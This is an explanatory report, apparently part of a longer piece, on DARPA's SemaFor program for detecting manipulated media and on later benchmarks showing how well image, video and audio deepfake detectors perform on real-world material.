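A better system would also count the checks that raise no alarm. A check is six times as likely to raise an alarm on a fake as on a real story (30 percent against 5), and 0.74 times as likely to raise none (70 percent against 95). Multiplying these ratios across all the checks gives the weight of the evidence. One alarm in ten checks gives about 0.4, which is evidence that the story is real, while three alarms in ten give about 25 in favor of a fake.

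If there are 100 real stories for every false one, a story with exactly three alarms has only about a 20 percent chance of being false, and it takes four alarms to make a story more likely false than real. In practice, the checks would also differ in reliability, so each would need its own weight.

This assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, and real ones often won't. If speech-recognition software gets a word wrong, the transcript may appear to contradict both the article and the video, so one mistake can cause two false alarms. Checks that use different kinds of evidence should be safer to combine. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) lists three kinds used in MediFor and SemaFor: digital, physical and semantic. For example, a strange pattern of pixels, an impossible shadow and a caption naming the wrong city are less likely to share one innocent cause.

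In *COVID-VTS*, Liu, Yacoob and Shrivastava (2023) at Maryland tested software that checks whether a claim, a video and the video's speech agree. SemaFor funded the work, but the money can't be traced to SRI's contract. They collected 10,000 claims paired with videos from Twitter posts and altered half of the pairs, for instance by changing "coronavirus" to "ebola" in the claim. The software compared the claim with the video, the claim with the speech, and the speech with the video. It was 68 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for people. Removing any one comparison lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that the three provided much the same information. In one failure, the video and the speech both concerned protests against vaccine mandates, but in different countries.

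Attribution could add a different kind of evidence. One tool in DARPA's catalog assigns an article to one of 30 news sites based on how the site compresses its images, a feature unrelated to the text's accuracy. Suppose such a check is ten times as likely to reject the claimed source of a false story as that of a real one. If it rejected the source of the three-alarm story, the chance that the story was false would rise from 20 to about 72 percent. The actual tool assigns every article to one of its 30 sites, so it would give the wrong source for a forgery made anywhere else.

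Characterization would mainly help analysts decide what to read first. DARPA (2019) planned to combine the scores from all three tasks to rank items for review. But in DARPA's NewsWire example, the evidence of malice included the number of mismatches, which the detection software had already counted, so adding the detection and characterization scores would count the mismatches twice.

SRI said its team was developing attribution and characterization as well as detection, but it doesn't appear to have published a test of the combined system. The catalog lists a text tool for characterizing misinformation, Knowledge Card, in which a large language model uses several small specialized ones. The catalog doesn't name the tool's maker or describe how well the tool identifies intent.

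## What became of the tools, and how well do such detectors work now?

DARPA evaluated the SemaFor teams at least four times, judging by a note in its software catalog. DARPA's public accounts give no scores for individual teams, so the results SRI published in 2022 for inserted speech can't be compared with official ones.

### A test on an unreleased image generator

DARPA has described a SemaFor experiment that imitated a forger building a new image generator, when defenders have no samples from it to train on. The teams tested their detectors on images from StyleGAN3 before NVIDIA released it. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI*, the detectors reached an AUC of at least 0.99, although the teams had no StyleGAN3 images to train on and knew nothing of its design. NVIDIA held back the generator until the detectors were available, then released it the same day.

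AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If the scores of real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 5 percent. That is a very good result, but StyleGAN3 was the successor to a generator the teams already knew, and an entirely different type of generator would have been a harder test.

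DARPA's account doesn't name the teams that achieved this. One detector from SRI's team did much worse on StyleGAN3. Yacoob's *GAN-Scanner* describes software for detecting synthetic faces, developed at the University of Maryland under contract HR001120C0124, which is SRI's contract number without the hyphens.

StyleGAN2, the earlier generator, turns a list of numbers into a face. Given a face, GAN-Scanner searches for the list that reproduces it most closely. A nearly perfect copy suggests that the face came from StyleGAN2 or a close relative, because real faces are slightly harder to reproduce. The software also shows the copy to the analyst, who can judge how well it matches. Yacoob made one version for fully visible faces and another for partly hidden ones. The table gives the share of images that each version classified correctly.

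| Test images | Full-face version | Partial-face version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs (three sets) | 93–95% | 85–93% |
| Two generators closely based on StyleGAN2 | 98–100% | 96–99% |
| StyleGAN3 | 60% | 83% |
| StyleGAN3, resized and compressed | 42–43% | 65–67% |
| MobileStyleGAN, a reduced StyleGAN2 | 27–31% | 36–38% |

The partial-face version came close to DARPA's first-phase target, which was to catch 80 percent of fakes at a 10 percent false alarm rate. It fell well short on images that had been resized and compressed, as they routinely are on social media sites. It also missed most faces from MobileStyleGAN, even though that generator is a slimmed-down version of the one GAN-Scanner was built around.

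NVIDIA supplied the StyleGAN3 images, and Yacoob had frozen the software in early 2021, before StyleGAN3 came out. This may therefore have been SRI's part in the same experiment, although Yacoob doesn't say so. Either way, the 0.99 figure doesn't represent the performance of every detector in the program.

### What DARPA released

In March 2024, during SemaFor's final phase, DARPA opened an online catalog of the program's software. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) reported that SemaFor and MediFor had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods". The catalog, which DARPA last updated five days later, lists 17.

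The catalog does not mention SRI. Five of the tools have a contact at Kitware and four have contacts at Purdue, both of which led algorithm teams. The other eight have no contact. One of those eight is probably GAN-Scanner, since it is a face detector that searches StyleGAN2 for the closest match and shows the result as evidence. If so, the catalog lists it under an open-source license, while Yacoob offers the software only on request, to organizations that review images in the public interest.

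None of the six audio tools appears to be SRI's. All six use the same type of neural network, and the four that list contacts are from Purdue. Three of Purdue's tools divide a recording into windows of 12, 18 or 24 seconds and keep the highest score, which is similar to SRI's method of averaging only the highest 5 percent of scores. The code for these three was still "to be published soon".

DARPA also started a series of public contests, the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE). DARPA's *Challenge 4* lists four contests between May and August 2024. Entrants had to detect synthetic images, identify the generator that made an image, determine whether the person shown in a talking-head video was also controlling it, and detect synthetic audio. The audio contest also tested whether processing a real recording makes it harder to distinguish from a fake. This matters because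 broadcasters and podcasters routinely process real speech, which detectors could then mistake for fake.

In 2024 DARPA and some SemaFor teams demonstrated detectors at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention. DARPA has not named those teams, so it's unclear whether SRI took part.

### After the program ended

SemaFor ended in September 2024. In March 2025 DARPA announced a cooperative research and development agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. The institute took over running the AI FORCE contests and agreed to announce their results and award research grants at academic conferences. The agreement doesn't commit the institute to maintaining the teams' detectors.

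DARPA arranged commercialization separately. In May 2025, Aptima, a company in Woburn, Massachusetts, announced a contract from the agency's Commercial Strategy Office to "explore commercial pathways" for SemaFor's tools (Aptima, 2025). Biometric Update describes the work more broadly, saying it includes finding markets and building prototypes for use outside the military. Aptima did not give the contract's value or list the tools. It calls itself SemaFor's test and evaluation lead, but DARPA had given that role to PAR Government Systems in 2021. Neither company has explained the difference.

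Neither announcement mentions SRI. SRI has developed its speech detectors separately in OLIVE, so the success or failure of Aptima's effort would be weak evidence about them.

### Images and videos from social media

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three of SemaFor's image detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The full collection had 232 images and 173 videos. Most were fake, and most of the fakes were from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used every detector as released, without further training. The table compares SemaFor's detectors with the detector that had the highest AUC in each of the other groups.

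| Detector | AUC, images | AUC, videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNNDetection (SemaFor) | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| KitwareDetector (SemaFor) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GANattribution (SemaFor) | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Best of 12 academic detectors | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Best specialized commercial tool | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Three SemaFor detectors did little better than guessing, and two of them did worse than guessing on images. Kitware's classified 99 percent of the fake images and all the fake videos as real. DARPA's briefing (2019) had called existing detectors "fragile" against a range of manipulation methods, but these three also fell short of the "highly robust" detectors it promised from SemaFor.

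The test was harsh, though. The program's detectors date from a time when most synthetic images came from generative adversarial networks, and they may not have been updated since. The researchers also counted memes, cartoons and Photoshop edits as fake, which a detector of AI-generated images would not necessarily catch. The AUCs are also rough, because the percentages for the SemaFor detectors correspond to a sample of 188 images, of which only 15 were real.

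At most one of the three tools, GANattribution, could be from SRI's team. Kitware built its own detector, and CNNDetection appears to match a catalog entry with a Kitware contact. GANattribution resembles an entry without a contact. That entry comes directly after the probable GAN-Scanner entry, which weakly suggests that Maryland made GANattribution too.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected a larger and more varied set, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Most came from people who had sent suspicious material to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, in 2024. People tend to send in what they can't judge, so the set is probably harder than a random sample of fakes. The researchers tested three open-source detectors for each medium, first as released and then after training them further on 60 percent of the new material. They also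 tested 22 commercial detectors.

| Medium | Average AUC on earlier tests | Average AUC on 2024 material | Best accuracy after more training | Best commercial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

The AUC fell by 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The paper gives 50 percent for video, but its scores work out to a drop of about 41 percent. All three groups of detectors performed close to chance on the new material.

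Further training recovered much of the loss for audio and video. This suggests that old training data was a large part of the problem and that detectors need regular updates to stay useful. Still, no commercial detector reached 90 percent accuracy, the researchers' low estimate for trained people.

### Speech outside the laboratory

The audio results of Chandra and colleagues are the most relevant to SRI's work. Their three open-source detectors had been nearly perfect on ASVspoof 2019, a collection that SRI also used for training and testing. On the 2024 recordings, their AUCs were 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58. SRI's 2022 method might have done better because it had more varied training data and, unlike these detectors, a real recording of the speaker for comparison. However, its low error on ASVspoof is not evidence that it would have.

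Even for the detectors with further training, background music lowered accuracy by 18 percent and raised the rate of missed fakes by 26 percent. SRI had expected forgers to add background music and had included such music in its training data.

The commercial audio score in the table may be too high. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. The labels therefore depend partly on the kind of product being tested.

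Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* that more varied training data can make a detector worse at handling unfamiliar speech. They trained detectors on speech from different vocoders, the programs that turn a description of speech into a sound wave, and tested them on unfamiliar vocoders, languages and recording conditions.

The best detector was trained on a single vocoder, HiFi-GAN. Its average equal error rate was 9 percent, compared with about 14 percent for detectors trained on several. Recording conditions made a large difference, with an error of 1 percent on Japanese read speech and 17 percent on YouTube audio. Combining five detectors trained the same way, each on only four speakers, gave an error of 5.7 percent on a separate collection of fakes from the internet, lower than that of earlier systems trained on far more data.

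But a detector trained on a different single vocoder, WaveGlow, had an average error of 32 percent. Garg and colleagues identified the best vocoder to train on by comparing results across the test conditions, which a defender facing a new generator can't do in advance. The results mean that adding more generators to the training data is not a reliable fix, but they don't show that SRI was wrong to train on several, since the study used a different kind of network.

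By late 2026, detectors had become very good at recognizing fully synthetic recordings. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, by Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) at Neural Defend, reports a test of the company's own commercial detector on 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections. The detector caught 99.6 percent of 4.8 million fully synthetic recordings. On clips from seven social media platforms, it caught 79 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 4 percent of real recordings.

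The detector did far worse when only part of a recording was synthetic. One collection has real recordings with a rewritten phrase, and another has recordings with a single replaced word. The detector caught only 31 to 37 percent of the replaced words, depending on the editing software. The table shows how much the length of the edit mattered.

| Synthetic share of the clip | Rewritten phrases caught | Replaced words caught |
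| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 10–25% | 27% | 25% |
| 25–50% | 65% | 63% |
| 50% or more | 95% | 93% |

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the detector usually rated these recordings as very likely to be real. It produces one result for the whole file, and Selvarajan and colleagues recommend examining recordings in segments when a single phrase matters.

SRI's method for inserted speech already worked that way in 2022. A two-second insertion takes up 7 percent of a 30-second recording, but it can take up 40 percent of a five-second window. If the rates in the table also held for short windows, the chance of detecting the insertion would rise from about 4 percent to about 65 percent. The commercial detector raised no false alarms on the 10,573 real recordings in the collection of rewritten phrases, so the extra false alarms from checking many windows might be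 acceptable.

None of these studies tested SRI's speech detectors or its other main idea, comparing a suspect recording with real speech from the same person. SemaFor and MediFor produced a similar tool for video, which learns a person's facial movements from about an hour of real footage. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI*, which gives no error rates, the tool can distinguish the person from both deepfakes and human impersonators. SRI's speech plugin isn't meant to detect human impersonators.

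### Do generators still make errors of meaning?

In fakes from 2024, people could still find the errors of meaning that DARPA had counted on. The labelers for Deepfake-Eval-2024 looked for impossible anatomy, socially implausible scenes, and mouths that didn't match the words, and they searched for each item's original source. The team's leader checked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with the original labeler on 7 to 9 percent of them, but in most of those cases one of the two had been unsure.

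However, the labelers discarded anything they couldn't decide on, so the fakes with the fewest errors were the most likely to be left out. They also didn't report how many fakes they identified from errors of meaning alone. The fakes in this collection and in Lin and colleagues' collection are at least a year old, and newer generators may make fewer mistakes.

GPT-5's AUC of 0.97 on political images might be evidence that software can now use meaning too, but online searches could also explain some of it. Lin and colleagues think that such models benefit from looking up facts online, but they didn't test the models with and without search. A model could identify a famous fake by finding a fact-checker's article about it, without detecting anything wrong with the picture.

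Statistical fingerprints have remained useful for detection longer than DARPA expected. Neural Defend's detector catches nearly all fully synthetic speech without checking whether the words make sense. It caught every replaced word when the editing software had processed the whole file, but only about a third when the rest of the recording was untouched. The words were the same in both cases, so the detector was evidently responding to traces of the processing.

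DARPA was right that forgers can hide such traces with little effort. In another of Neural Defend's tests, the detector caught 99.8 percent of cloned voices in the original files, but 58 percent of the same kind of fakes after they were played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

Better generators will not remove every error of meaning, because DARPA's definition also covered conflicts with the real world. A generator can learn to draw matching earrings, but a video of a sunny rally on a day when it rained would still be wrong, and software with access to weather records could find the conflict. But a forger can also check the weather, and changing one word in a genuine interview may not contradict any record.
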